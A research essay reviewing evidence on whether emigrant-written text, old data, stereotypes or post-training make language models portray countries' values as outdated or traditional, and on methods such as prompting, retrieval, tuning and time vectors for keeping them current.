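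Text written by emigrants can make a model's picture of their homeland older only if emigrants write a large share of the text, their values resemble the homeland's past more than its present, and the model picks up the difference. Emigrants seem to write a lot of the text in some languages. Research on their values is mixed, and a limited literature search found no direct test of the effect on models.

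### Who writes the text

Wikipedia is a good place to start because developers often train language models on it and its servers record where edits come from. In *Edits by project and country of origin*, Martin (2006) used internet addresses to work out which country each edit came from. The table shows some of the results.

| Wikipedia edition | Largest share from a homeland | Largest share from North America |
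|---|---|---|
| Kannada | India, 27.1% | United States, 69.9% |
| Marathi | not listed | United States, 50.3% |
| Bengali | Bangladesh, 60.6% | United States, 23.7% |
| Tamil | Sri Lanka, 43.2% | Canada, 21.1% |
| Russian | Russia, 54.7% | United States, 11.8% |
| Japanese | Japan, 93.2% | United States, 2.1% |

These figures are twenty years old, and the ones for Indian languages are based on few edits. A handful of enthusiasts in one American city could have produced the Kannada result. In Martin's table, more than a fifth of Danish, Norwegian and Romanian edits are attributed to the Netherlands, presumably because automated accounts ran on servers there. The American shares could be inflated for a similar reason.

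Emigrants matter much less in some larger Wikipedia editions. According to Smallbones (2019), in *How many people edit in your favorite language?*, the United States has the fifth-largest population of native Spanish speakers but supplied only 1.9% of the Spanish edition's very active editors (those with at least 100 edits in the month) in September 2019. The Persian edition had at least 11 very active editors in the United States that month, but Smallbones doesn't give the edition's total. The Wikimedia Foundation withheld data for about 30 countries, including China, for privacy reasons.

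Most of Chinese Wikipedia's writers outside the mainland are not emigrants in the usual sense. Between April 2010 and March 2011, 37.8% of its edits came from Taiwan, 26.2% from Hong Kong, 17.7% from mainland China, and 8.4% from the United States and Canada combined. The Chinese government has blocked the edition on the mainland since 2015, and accounts differ on how many mainland editors remain. In The Signpost (2019), a newspaper for Wikipedia's volunteers, one editor estimated that Hong Kong, Taiwan and the mainland each supplied about a third of contributors. Fast Company Middle East describes the mainlanders as a small but committed part of the community. Either way, a model that learned about Chinese society from this edition would learn much of it from people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, whose societies have their own histories of changing values.

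*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) describes earlier research on China's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia. Editors outside the mainland also contributed less after the block, apparently because they had lost many of their readers, so the site was not simply left to emigrants. Mainland writers moved elsewhere. By 2019, the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its contributors must register their real names, and reviewers check every edit before publication. People in China have therefore written plenty of text, but it may not show what they think about politics.

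Iran had a more extreme interruption in 2026, when the state blacked out the internet for 88 days (Amjadi, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, 2026). Traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for much of that time, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). Iranians abroad could keep writing, so their share of new Persian text probably rose sharply. But 88 days is only about 1% of the time covered by a 25-year web archive, so the effect on a model trained on the whole archive would probably be small.

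An author's location is also a poor guide to whose views a text reflects. Radio Zamaneh (2019), a Persian-language outlet based in the Netherlands, reported on a debate among Iranians abroad about whether the Iranian state was using volunteers to censor Persian Wikipedia. SOMO's *Wikipedia's challenges in Iran* raises similar concerns about people working for the state. If these concerns are justified, Persian Wikipedia could reflect the government's outlook even with many contributors abroad.

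Exile newspapers and broadcasters may supply more diaspora text than Wikipedia does, but the search found no figures for their share of any web collection. Counting everything written about a homeland from abroad would overstate that share. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the Locality of Participation and Voice on Wikipedia* reports that people living elsewhere write most of the Wikipedia content about some regions, and many of those people have never lived in the region they write about.

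Researchers who study language and values often have to set this problem aside. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), for example, explicitly assumes that the text available in a language is balanced across its society's values, but acknowledges that digital text may lean left because younger people do. This would tend to make a society look more liberal than it is, whereas the usual worry about emigrants is that their writing makes it look more traditional.

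### Models fit some places better than others

Early evidence suggests that a model reflects where its text came from. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) collected English-language tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries and grouped them into 86,186 samples. Each sample had one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "school" and "family", to reduce the effect of differences in subject matter.

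They then measured the perplexity of each sample for two families of models, OPT and BLOOM. Both families predicted tweets from North America and the United Kingdom best, and tweets from South and Southeast Asia worst. The pattern was nearly the same in larger and smaller models, and mostly the same in both families, although they were trained on different data. Neither wealth nor geography nor the sociolinguistic factors the researchers tested fully explained it.

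If a model fits the English of Toronto better than the English of Delhi, an Indian emigrant in Toronto may write the kind of text that the model fits best. The data from Dunn and colleagues can't confirm this, because they grouped people by where they were tweeting from and so counted an emigrant in Toronto as part of Toronto. Perplexity also rises with unfamiliar place names, slang and grammar, which have nothing to do with values. The models are also several years old and small, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

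### Do emigrants keep the values they left with?

Some values survive emigration, even across generations. *Migration and Cultural Change* (Rapoport, Sardoschau and Silve, 2021) reviews studies that found such persistence in family ties, women's employment, birth rates and support for redistributing income.

The economists Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc used this persistence to estimate how much people in a country trusted one another in periods without surveys. They inferred this from the answers of Americans whose ancestors had emigrated from that country. Their assumption that descendants preserve a homeland's past is very close to the idea that diaspora text reflects an older version of the homeland. But Algan and Cahuc compared groups of Americans with one another, so influences that all the groups shared in America would largely cancel out. Their method could therefore work with only a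 small inherited difference, even if most of the descendants' beliefs came from the United States.

How much immigrants retain of their homeland's values seems to depend on how their new country treats them. Wimmer and Soehl (2014) analysed survey answers from almost 100,000 people in 23 European countries, covering 305 immigrant groups and the native majorities. Only groups with legal or social disadvantages held values significantly different from the majority's. Their children partly kept these values, and Wimmer and Soehl attribute this to disadvantage blocking their path into the mainstream. Prosperous immigrants with secure legal status may therefore hold much the same values as the majority, and they probably also have more time to write online.

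Rapoport and colleagues argue that emigrants change the countries they left. They used the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2014 to measure how similar pairs of countries were, and found that more migration between two countries was followed by greater similarity about five years later. Migrants could cause this by bringing their own values with them, by influencing their new neighbours, or by adopting the new country's values and passing them on to people at home. The researchers worked out how each process would affect the survey results, and the results best fitted the last one, which they call cultural remittances.

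This is evidence against the simple view that emigrants preserve their homeland's culture as it was when they left, because people can only pass on new values they have absorbed. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers compared whole countries and inferred what emigrants had done. Cultural remittances would also make emigrants and people at home more alike, leaving less of a difference for a model to learn.

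The direction of the influence depends on where emigrants go. After Russia's 1998 financial crisis, many Moldovans left for either Russia or Western democracies. According to research that Rapoport and colleagues cite, emigration to Russia and emigration to the West later shifted political preferences in Moldova in opposite directions. An earlier version of the paper, *Migration and Cultural Change* (2020), describes a similar contrast in birth rates. In Morocco and Turkey, whose emigrants mostly went to the West, communities with high emigration had fewer births than similar communities. In Egypt, whose emigrants often went to the Gulf states, they had more. So two groups of emigrants from the same country could shift a model's picture of that country in different directions.

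Even before they leave, emigrants also tend to be younger, better educated and more supportive of democracy than people who stay. Rapoport and colleagues give the example of the Germans who fled to the United States after the failed revolutions of 1848. Their support for democracy put them at odds with the governments they had left, and a model trained on their letters would have made Germany look more democratic than it was. Other emigrants leave for work, or because a revolution has ended a social order they liked, and their writing could make a country look more traditional.

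Emigrants can stay attached to a culture without keeping its old values. Khatua, Jurgens and Weber (2026), in *Digital Diasporas*, used Facebook's advertising data to study immigrants in the United States from eight countries, including Bangladesh, Germany, India and Mexico. They compared the share of immigrants interested in their homeland's food, music, films and sport with the share of people at home who were. Immigrants retained more of these interests when their homeland was more distant from the United States, where distance included geography, income and culture. But watching new Indian films and following the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, could just as well keep an emigrant's picture of India current.

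Much of this research compares immigrants with the people around them, which can't show whether diaspora text reflects an older version of the homeland's culture. A Turkish immigrant in Germany might be more traditional than most Germans and still less traditional than most people in Turkey today. To show that emigrants preserve the past, researchers would have to compare emigrants' values with those of people at home, both now and when the emigrants left, but none of these studies makes both comparisons.

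### How far lopsided authorship could skew the picture

A hypothetical example shows what would happen if emigrants did hold different values. Suppose that emigrants make up 5% of a people but write 40% of its text. A certain view has the support of 60% of those at home and 40% of emigrants, and everyone's writing reflects their own view. Support in the text and among the whole people would then be:

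text: 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 52%

people: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59%

The text understates support by seven points. Now suppose the views are the other way round, with 40% support at home and 60% among emigrants. The text suggests 48% support when the true figure is 41%, so it overstates support by the same amount. In both cases the error is the difference between the emigrants' share of the text and their share of the people, multiplied by the difference in support:

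(0.40 − 0.05) × (40 − 60) = −7 points

Whether the skewed figure looks old depends on how opinion at home has moved. If support at home had risen from 50 to 60% between two surveys, a model that answered 52% would seem to reflect the earlier survey, even if every page in its training data were new. If support had fallen from 70 to 60%, the same answer would be below even the latest figure, and the usual measure would record no lag. Text by emigrants who are more conservative than people at home can therefore make a model's picture of a society look out of date if support there has risen, but current if it has fallen.

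The error in this example is modest, even though emigrants wrote 40% of the text. The World Values Survey interviews only people living in the country, so its figure would be 60%. A model that answered 52% would be off by 0.08 on the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is about Llama's typical error in the study by Saha and colleagues. If emigrants wrote only 10% of the text, the model would answer 58%, and the error would be too small to notice.

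The skew could be smaller in practice, because emigrants also write about their new country, and a phrase such as "here in Toronto" gives a model some information about which society a page describes. A model might therefore learn that Indo-Canadians hold one view and people in India another. However, emigrants probably write a larger share of the text about their homeland in English than in its own language, so the skew could be larger for questions in English.

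### Do models absorb the difference?

The closest study to a direct test, by Yang and Roberts, used word embeddings, a much simpler technology than today's language models. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Yang and Roberts used the same method to build embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, then checked whether words for concepts such as elections, freedom and protest were closer to positive or negative words. The two sets differed significantly.

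The differences also affected a practical task. The researchers trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using the same training data and changing only the embeddings. The programs' classifications of headlines about democracy, the Chinese Communist Party and historical events differed significantly. So a model can absorb differences between two bodies of text in the same language. But Baidu Baike and Wikipedia differ in censorship as well as in who writes them, and the study didn't compare either set of embeddings with surveys from different years.

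Other results suggest that local text doesn't automatically give a model local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared models' answers to 94 questions about values with public opinion in India and the United States. None of the models, including those built specifically for India, leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and prompts that emphasised Indian culture made little difference. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) found that several multilingual models associated different values with different cultures, but that these associations didn't match the results of values surveys. If models absorb the values of people in the homeland so imperfectly, they may not absorb the finer differences between those people and emigrants.

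Models may also blend the views of writers from several countries. Liu and colleagues found that asking a question in a country's language moved answers closer to that country's public opinion mainly when few other countries used the language. Asking in Spanish may produce something like the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. A diaspora's writing could also be part of such a blend, but the researchers didn't test that.

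### Communities that a border divides

Official documents can also shape how a model describes ethnic communities that live in more than one country. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied nine communities that live on both sides of China's border with Southeast Asia, such as the Hani in China, whose relatives in Thailand are called the Akha. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions about each community, in English and in Chinese. Another model checked the answers for five ways of tying a community to a single state, such as describing it only as a Chinese minority.

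This happened in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers, and both models did it more often in Chinese than in English. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about the same cross-border ties, and the models' longer answers scored about the same whether they had got the short question right (8.50 out of 12) or not (8.35). In one case, a model agreed that the Hani and Akha shared a culture, then denied any connection when asked to describe it.

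Sun and colleagues think official categories are a likely influence. In the 1950s, China began sorting its population into what became 56 recognised groups, and models may have learned from documents that use these categories to treat each group as belonging to one country. If so, a document written this year could pass on a classification from seventy years ago. But the researchers did not examine training data, and they note that Chinese may simply offer a ready-made national label.

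The study provides no evidence about emigrants' values. Its questions were about identity and history rather than moral views, and many of these communities are older than the borders that divide them, so their members in Thailand or Myanmar are not necessarily emigrants. The study does suggest that a state's description of a people can outweigh accounts from across the border, which is a reason not to assume that writers abroad dominate a model's picture of their homeland.

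### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on text in the same language, including diaspora text for only one of them. In its place, the other copy would need text by people in the homeland, matched for subject, length and date of writing. Otherwise, the second copy might do worse because it had less text to learn from, or seem more current because its text was newer.

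Researchers would then ask both models to estimate how people in the homeland answer survey questions, without giving a year in the prompt, and compare the estimates with surveys from at least two dates. Questions on which opinion had shifted a lot would work best. If diaspora text makes the picture older, the estimates from the model trained on it should be closer to the earlier survey than the other model's are.

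The researchers should also ask emigrants the same questions, and repeat the experiment for a homeland whose emigrants are more liberal than the people who stayed. If diaspora text made both homelands look more traditional, the emigrants' own values could not explain the result. Sorting the text by author would be the hardest part, because a web address can show that an article comes from an exile newspaper but usually not that a forum user moved abroad in 1985.

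## Does a traditional portrait of a culture come from old data?

A model could describe a country as more traditional than it is because it learned from old text, or from text by emigrants who remember an earlier time. But recent text could have the same effect if it was written by foreigners who mostly associate the country with temples and festivals. A model might also write about every country in the same nostalgic style, or post-training might slant its answers. The cause matters because newer training data would correct an outdated picture but not a stereotype that people still repeat.

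### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, gave OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They repeated it with the adjective for each of 235 other countries and territories. They included the word "potential" because, in early tests without it, the model often summarised existing novels. They generated 50 stories for each country or territory, or 11,800 in all.

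The stories often repeated much the same plot. In most of the American stories, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, where people are leaving or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit warns a young woman that people and nature have fallen out of balance, and she often restores the balance by bringing the village together. In one story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones and the lure of the city, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some of the Indian protagonists leave their village for an education, but many of them come back.

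Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the model is biased in its plots as well as its words and images, and that the plots favour stability over change and tradition over growth. They closely read the stories for only four nationalities (Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli) and sampled the others, so their claim about all 236 countries is a judgement rather than a count.

Several details suggest that the nostalgia doesn't come from old text. The stories contain smartphones, property developers and extreme weather. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin "The Last Train", and the abandoned railway station stands for better days. Trains often stood for technological progress in twentieth-century American literature, so a story that treats them as relics reflects a later perspective.

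The plot also has a modern model in the television films of the American company Hallmark, which it closely resembles except that it lacks their romance. Rettberg and Wigers cite a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films, in which 40% had a heroine who returned to the small town where she grew up. Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

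The plot is so similar for Ghana and the United States that it looks more like a model's habitual way of writing than something learned from any one country's past. Rettberg and Wigers leave the cause open. Developers filter violent and sexual material out of training data and use post-training to make models avoid such subjects, which could leave little for a plot except a mild local problem. The prompt may also contribute, since asking for a "Norwegian story" encourages a model to include fjords and folklore. The researchers generated another 50 stories without naming a nationality, and comparing the two sets could show how much of the nostalgia comes from the adjective.

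### What people call important in their own culture

MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used a more direct method than fiction to find out how a model describes a country. They started from a survey that asked people in nine countries which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. People answered in their own words, and a language model sorted the answers into eleven categories, such as architecture, cuisine, fashion and religious rituals.

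The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country's culture, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded which of the eleven categories appeared in each response, including its own. This gave every country one set of percentages from its people and one from each model.

On average across the nine countries, buildings and other physical places made up 45% of what people named, social customs 14%, religious rituals 3% and fashion about 1.5%. The models gave almost equal weight to every category. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues say that this exaggerates exotic features such as ritual and dress, and compare it to the "tourist gaze", sociologist John Urry's term for visitors' focus on whatever looks unusual. The three models also made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared bias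 from similar training data.

The even spread could produce both results without any bias toward the exotic. If a model's answers are divided equally among eleven categories, each gets about 9%, far more than people gave to ritual or dress. Long answers tend to mention a bit of everything, whereas a survey respondent may name a single thing, like the Brazilian who wrote only "accents".

The correlation is high for a similar reason. An error here is the model's percentage minus the people's percentage, so the people's percentages enter into every model's errors. They vary a great deal between categories, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, mainly because architecture is so far ahead. Suppose that two models gave each category about 9%, and that their small departures from this were random and unrelated, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their errors would still correlate at:

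12² ÷ (12² + 2²) = 0.97

So the models may share little more than a habit of covering everything.

People's own answers were often traditional too. A Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples and visits to family graves, a French one listed bread, wine, cheese and berets, and an Indian one named the Ram temple in Ayodhya. Many people evidently take "culture" to mean heritage. A model that describes a country's culture in terms of temples and festivals may be following this usage, and could still correctly estimate how many people there approve of divorce.

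### Writing as an insider or an outsider

If foreigners' stereotypes are the cause, a model should treat its home culture differently from others. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) tested this by having five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries. The 4,000 prompts varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model then judged whether the reporter seemed like an insider or an outsider. The table shows how often the reporter was judged an outsider in five of the countries.

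| Model | United States | India | China | Mexico | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 51% | 42% | 57% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 39% | 49% | 63% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 21% | 46% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 19% | 45% | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 21% | 48% | 52% | 59% | 79% |

The most distinctive words in the American interviews included "individualism", "inclusion" and "systemic". For China they included "piety", "dynasty" and "lantern", and for Papua New Guinea "tribes" and "ceremonial". The word "traditional" was among the most typical words for most other countries, but not for the United States.

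Old data alone would not explain this contrast, because the web is full of old American text too, and neither would a house style that is the same for every country. How traditional a country looks seems to depend partly on what the model has to write, since the Americans in gpt-4o-mini's stories were as nostalgic as everyone else.

Wan and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked knowledge. They gave ChatGPT five relevant documents from Wikipedia or Reddit with each prompt, and the gap between countries did not shrink. This is weak evidence against old data as the cause, because they did not choose the documents for being recent. The evidence is also weak because they measured the reporter's stance, and a reporter can sound foreign while asking about current events.

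Instructions to avoid assumptions and stereotypes narrowed the gap by making the model write as an outsider more often. On a smaller set of prompts, the outsider share for GPT-4o rose from 43 to 77% for China and from 0 to 49% for the United States. Because a few sentences of instruction changed the stance this much, it seems to be partly a way of writing that the model can change, rather than a fixed gap in its knowledge.

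Outsiders' stereotypes aren't always about tradition. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and asked crowdworkers which themes each description contained. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture, which included art, museums and architecture, were in the Western world. Seven of the ten that scored highest on the economy, which included growth and poverty, were in Africa or Asia. African cities had the highest economy scores of any continent and relatively low culture scores.

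In a second test, Qadri and colleagues told a model about a traveller's interests and asked which city to visit. None of the 280 responses recommended a city in western, eastern or central Africa. The model recommended South Asian cities mostly to travellers interested in spirituality, and it usually suggested Varanasi, a holy city in India.

The researchers trace these patterns to a long-standing contrast in Western media between a cultured north and a developing south. If they are right, the stereotype is old but the articles that repeat it may be new, so removing every page written before 2020 from the training data would leave much of the stereotype in place.

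### Errors that point away from the past

The cultural map can show whether a model portrays a country as more traditional than it is because, unlike the stories, interviews and city descriptions, it can be checked against surveys. Daryani and colleagues reported the direction of each model's errors as well as their size. In the table, a positive number means that, on average over 40 countries, the model placed countries closer to the secular or self-expression end than the latest surveys did.

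| Model | Traditional to secular | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | +0.085 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.067 | +0.118 |

Nearly all of these countries have moved towards both secular and self-expression values, so a model with an outdated picture of them should have negative numbers in both columns, but none does. Claude and GPT make countries look slightly too traditional but also too self-expressive, which doesn't match a typical country at any earlier date. Qwen makes countries look more secular and more self-expressive than the surveys do.

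The errors towards tradition are also small, at about an eighth of the average country's distance from the centre of the map, and their 95% intervals only just exclude zero. Some of the apparent error towards self-expression may reflect real change, because the latest surveys are several years old and some countries have probably moved further in that direction since. That would be more evidence against an outdated picture, at least on that axis.

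A strong house style should also make countries look alike. Daryani and colleagues compared the distances between countries in the models' estimates with those in the surveys. The models clearly placed countries too close together in only three of eight cases: Claude on both axes and Qwen on the self-expression axis. These estimates therefore don't generally show the sameness found in gpt-4o-mini's stories, though the stories came from an older and smaller model.

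### The opinions models give as their own

Post-training could explain why models place countries too far towards self-expression, if it gives models liberal opinions that bias their estimates of other people's opinions. Pourdavood (2026) measured such opinions in Claude Sonnet 4 in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Pourdavood gave the model the 55 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey that countries disagree on most, and told it to pick the option closest to its own view.

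On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. Its overall score for self-expression was 1.88, just above the highest national score, Denmark's 1.87. On the traditional-to-secular axis, it scored close to Germany.

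Claude answers like a very liberal individual, and many people have views as extreme. A national average can only reach 10 if every respondent says 10, so any Dane who gives that answer is also outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may exaggerate the result.

Claude's opinions were also hard to shift. Pourdavood turned the survey questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son had come out as gay, and added a sentence saying which country the user was writing from. Another copy of Claude rated the position each reply implied. Naming the country changed this rating in only a quarter of comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's own values. Pourdavood suspects that the opinions come from training on the constitution, but had no version of the model without that training to compare, so they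 could also come from pretraining or human ratings.

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared six models' answers to a survey with those of six age groups. In the United States and China, the models' answers were closest to those of younger people on most of thirteen topics, though not on happiness and well-being. The tendency was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria. If the models' own opinions came from the past, one might expect them to agree most with older people instead. The study ranked the age groups by their distance from the model, so a very small difference could count as much as a large one. The models also date from the time of GPT-3.5, so the results may not apply to current ones.

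A model's own opinions may not carry over to its descriptions of countries. Sonnet 4's own answers are fairly secular, yet the later Opus 4.8 describes countries as slightly more traditional than they are. If a model's opinions do affect its estimates, the effect varies by subject.

### Telling the explanations apart

Opinions on obedience in children can help distinguish between the explanations, because Australians have come to value obedience less and Pakistanis more. The table shows the error to expect under each explanation if someone asks a model about the two countries without giving a date.

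| Main cause | Estimate for Australia | Estimate for Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Too high | Too low |
| Outsiders' stereotypes | About right | Too high |
| A nostalgic house style | Too high | Too high |
| Liberal post-training | Too low | Too low |

Two countries would not be enough, since any model makes some errors by chance, but the surveys cover many questions and countries where opinion has moved against the general trend. If old data is the main cause, a model's answers about a country should also match the same earlier survey on many different questions. A stereotype might match an old survey on obedience by coincidence, but probably not on trust, petitions and national pride as well.

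Countries that have hardly changed provide another check, because old data still describes them accurately. Any traditional slant there must have a different cause. Two of the four stable countries on the cultural map, Russia and the Philippines, are among the five that the models placed most accurately, as the old-data explanation predicts. However, Brazil and Kyrgyzstan are also among the five, and they have moved steadily in one direction. Four of the five largest errors are for countries in East and Southeast Asia, so region may matter more than change. Daryani and colleagues report the direction of the errors only as averages over all 40 countries, which could hide a traditional slant in some of them.

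None of these comparisons shows which stage of training introduces an error. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, makes this point about cultural distortion in general and asks for experiments that link particular training choices to the results. The simplest experiment would give the same survey questions to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and to its tuned version. An error that appears only in the tuned version must come from post-training.

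Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to show both the base and post-trained models a few completed survey tables and let them fill in the next one. If the base model already made the error, post-training could not be its source. The error could still come from old text or from text written by outsiders, and researchers would have to compare countries like Australia and Pakistan to tell which.

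## What keeps a model's picture of a society current?

When old data causes an error, newer information should correct it. The cheapest way to supply that information is in the prompt, followed by tuning the model and then by training it further on recent web text. Some researchers have also tried to forecast changes in values before the next survey comes out. Most of the evidence on tuning and retraining concerns facts and language, so it may not carry over to values.

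### Steering a model through the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of steering a model, which means changing the prompt to move the model's answers towards those of a particular group. Persona steering tells the model to pretend to be from a given country. Few-shot steering does the same and adds five survey questions with the country's real answer percentages. Language steering puts the whole prompt into the country's language, with question wording from the WVS's translated questionnaires.

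They covered eight languages and ten countries, and chose countries where the WVS had used only one language. A perfect match scores 1, as in their comparison of survey waves, but these scores cover 144 questions from Wave 7.

| Prompt | China, average of 8 models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of 8 models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, English | 0.8124 | 0.8348 | 0.8408 | 0.8826 |
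| No steering, local language | 0.8365 | 0.8601 | 0.8608 | 0.8801 |
| Persona, English | 0.8357 | 0.8953 | 0.8607 | 0.9129 |
| Persona, local language | 0.8593 | 0.8979 | 0.8771 | 0.9130 |
| Persona and examples, English | 0.8601 | 0.8996 | 0.8576 | 0.8983 |
| Persona and examples, local language | 0.8771 | 0.9041 | 0.8903 | 0.9219 |

For China, real examples and a Chinese prompt together raised the average score from 0.8124 to 0.8771, which cut the distance from the survey by about a third. Across all ten countries, switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompt type.

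Prompting in the local language helped GPT-5, the newest model, less than it helped the older ones. GPT-5's score for China rose by 0.06 when the prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person, and by only another 0.003 when the prompt was also in Chinese. For Germany, writing the persona prompt in German added almost nothing, but including the five real examples lowered the score unless the prompt was also in German.

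None of this shows that steering makes an answer more current, because Liu and colleagues compared the steered answers only with Wave 7. An answer that becomes more Chinese moves closer to the China of 2018, but probably also to the China of 2007. Scoring the same answers against Waves 5 and 6 would show whether they also became more current.

Few-shot steering is the only one of the three that supplies dated information, and that information is only as current as the survey it comes from. For China, the interviews are from 2018. Because five questions are cheap to ask, a pollster could put them to a new sample every year and use the results to adjust a model's estimates for the other 139. This would work only if changes in opinion on the five questions were related to changes on the rest, and trends often differ from one question to the next.

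### Looking up evidence before answering

Retrieval automates the search for information about a society. A program searches a collection of documents, such as recent surveys or local newspapers, and adds the ones that seem relevant to the prompt, while the model's parameters stay the same. If a survey asked exactly the user's question, the model only has to copy the percentages. It has to infer the answer when the survey asked something slightly different, or when the survey is old and later events may have changed people's minds.

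Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tested a case close to that of an old survey. Their main experiment trained models to forecast values, but they also ran untuned models with extra material in the prompt. A typical prompt described American women aged 45 to 59 with higher education and a medium income, and asked how such a person would answer a World Values Survey question in 2017. The researchers could add the group's most common answer from the 2011 survey, and could also add a short, model-written account of how three events between the two surveys might have affected opinion.

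Adding the earlier answer raised Qwen3-14B's score on Chinese groups from 59.8 to 67.3 out of 100, and adding the events as well raised it to 72.2. With both, GPT-4o-mini's score on American groups rose from 55.0 to 70.0. But GLM4-9B gained only about two points on Chinese groups. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the earlier answer than without it, perhaps because it sometimes refused to respond.

The choice of events mattered even more. The system first assigned each question to a broad theme, such as religious values or security, and then looked for events related to that theme. When the researchers picked three events at random instead, the score for Chinese groups fell to 49.6. Matching events directly to the wording of the question gave 58.2. Both scores are well below the 67.3 that Qwen3-14B achieved with no events, so adding poorly chosen events can lower the score.

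Local news and forum posts retrieved for a model are recent, but the people who write them may differ from the population, and the search program selects only some of what they write. A national survey is older but at least has a known sample.

### Tuning a model towards a chosen year

Extra information has to be included in every prompt, but tuning changes the model's parameters, so users get the effect without asking for it. Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 towards a chosen year using their questions about facts that keep changing, such as who holds a title.

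The researchers wanted the model to use its newest knowledge rather than learn new facts, so they gave it each training question with the target year and sampled ten answers. They kept the 5,000 questions on which those answers came closest to being right. Then they tuned the model on the correct answers for that year, without mentioning the year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages.

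Tuning raised the model's score against the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.9, only slightly more than the 27.4 it had reached with the year and five examples in the prompt. The advantage of tuning is that nobody has to write the prompt. As a control, the researchers tuned the model on answers from randomly chosen years, which generally did not move it towards a recent date, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

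Tuning can also shift a model's answers towards an earlier year. A version tuned to 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on the 2010 answers as the original model did. Another version learned to begin by stating the latest year for which it seemed able to answer correctly. It scored slightly lower on the 2022 answers (25.7) but gave more answers that had been right at some point.

The method can't supply knowledge that a model never acquired. Even after tuning, Llama 2 did best when the target was 2019.

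If a model has stored both the old and the new holder of a title, tuning can teach it to prefer the new one. This may not work for values, because the model may never have stored, for example, what percentage of Canadians accepted abortion in either an earlier survey or the latest one. An equivalent test for values would be to tune a model on the latest survey's percentages for some questions, then check whether its answers to other questions moved towards that survey and away from earlier ones.

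### Adding and subtracting periods

Because a model's parameters are just numbers, researchers can subtract one version of a model from another. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, tuned copies of Google's T5 model on text from single years, and then subtracted the original parameters from each copy. They call the result a time vector:

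time vector for a year = parameters after tuning on that year − original parameters

Vectors for neighbouring years turned out to be more alike than vectors for distant ones. This suggested that a mixture of two might suit the years between them:

blended model = original + a × (vector for the first year) + (1 − a) × (vector for the last year)

Blending models tuned on different years helped most clearly in identifying political affiliation from text, using data from 2015 to 2020. On the years in between, a model tuned on 2015 averaged 0.69 out of 1 and a model tuned on 2020 averaged 0.70. An even blend of the two reached 0.78, although neither was tuned on data from those years. Models tuned on the year being tested reached 0.83. The benefit was much smaller for predicting news text, where blending lowered perplexity only from 13.84 to 13.77.

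Nylund and colleagues also tried to update a model to a newer year without any newly labelled examples. They started with a model that could do a task for an old year, added the vector for general text from the newer year, and subtracted the vector for general text from the old one. The larger models usually improved, especially when the two years were far apart.

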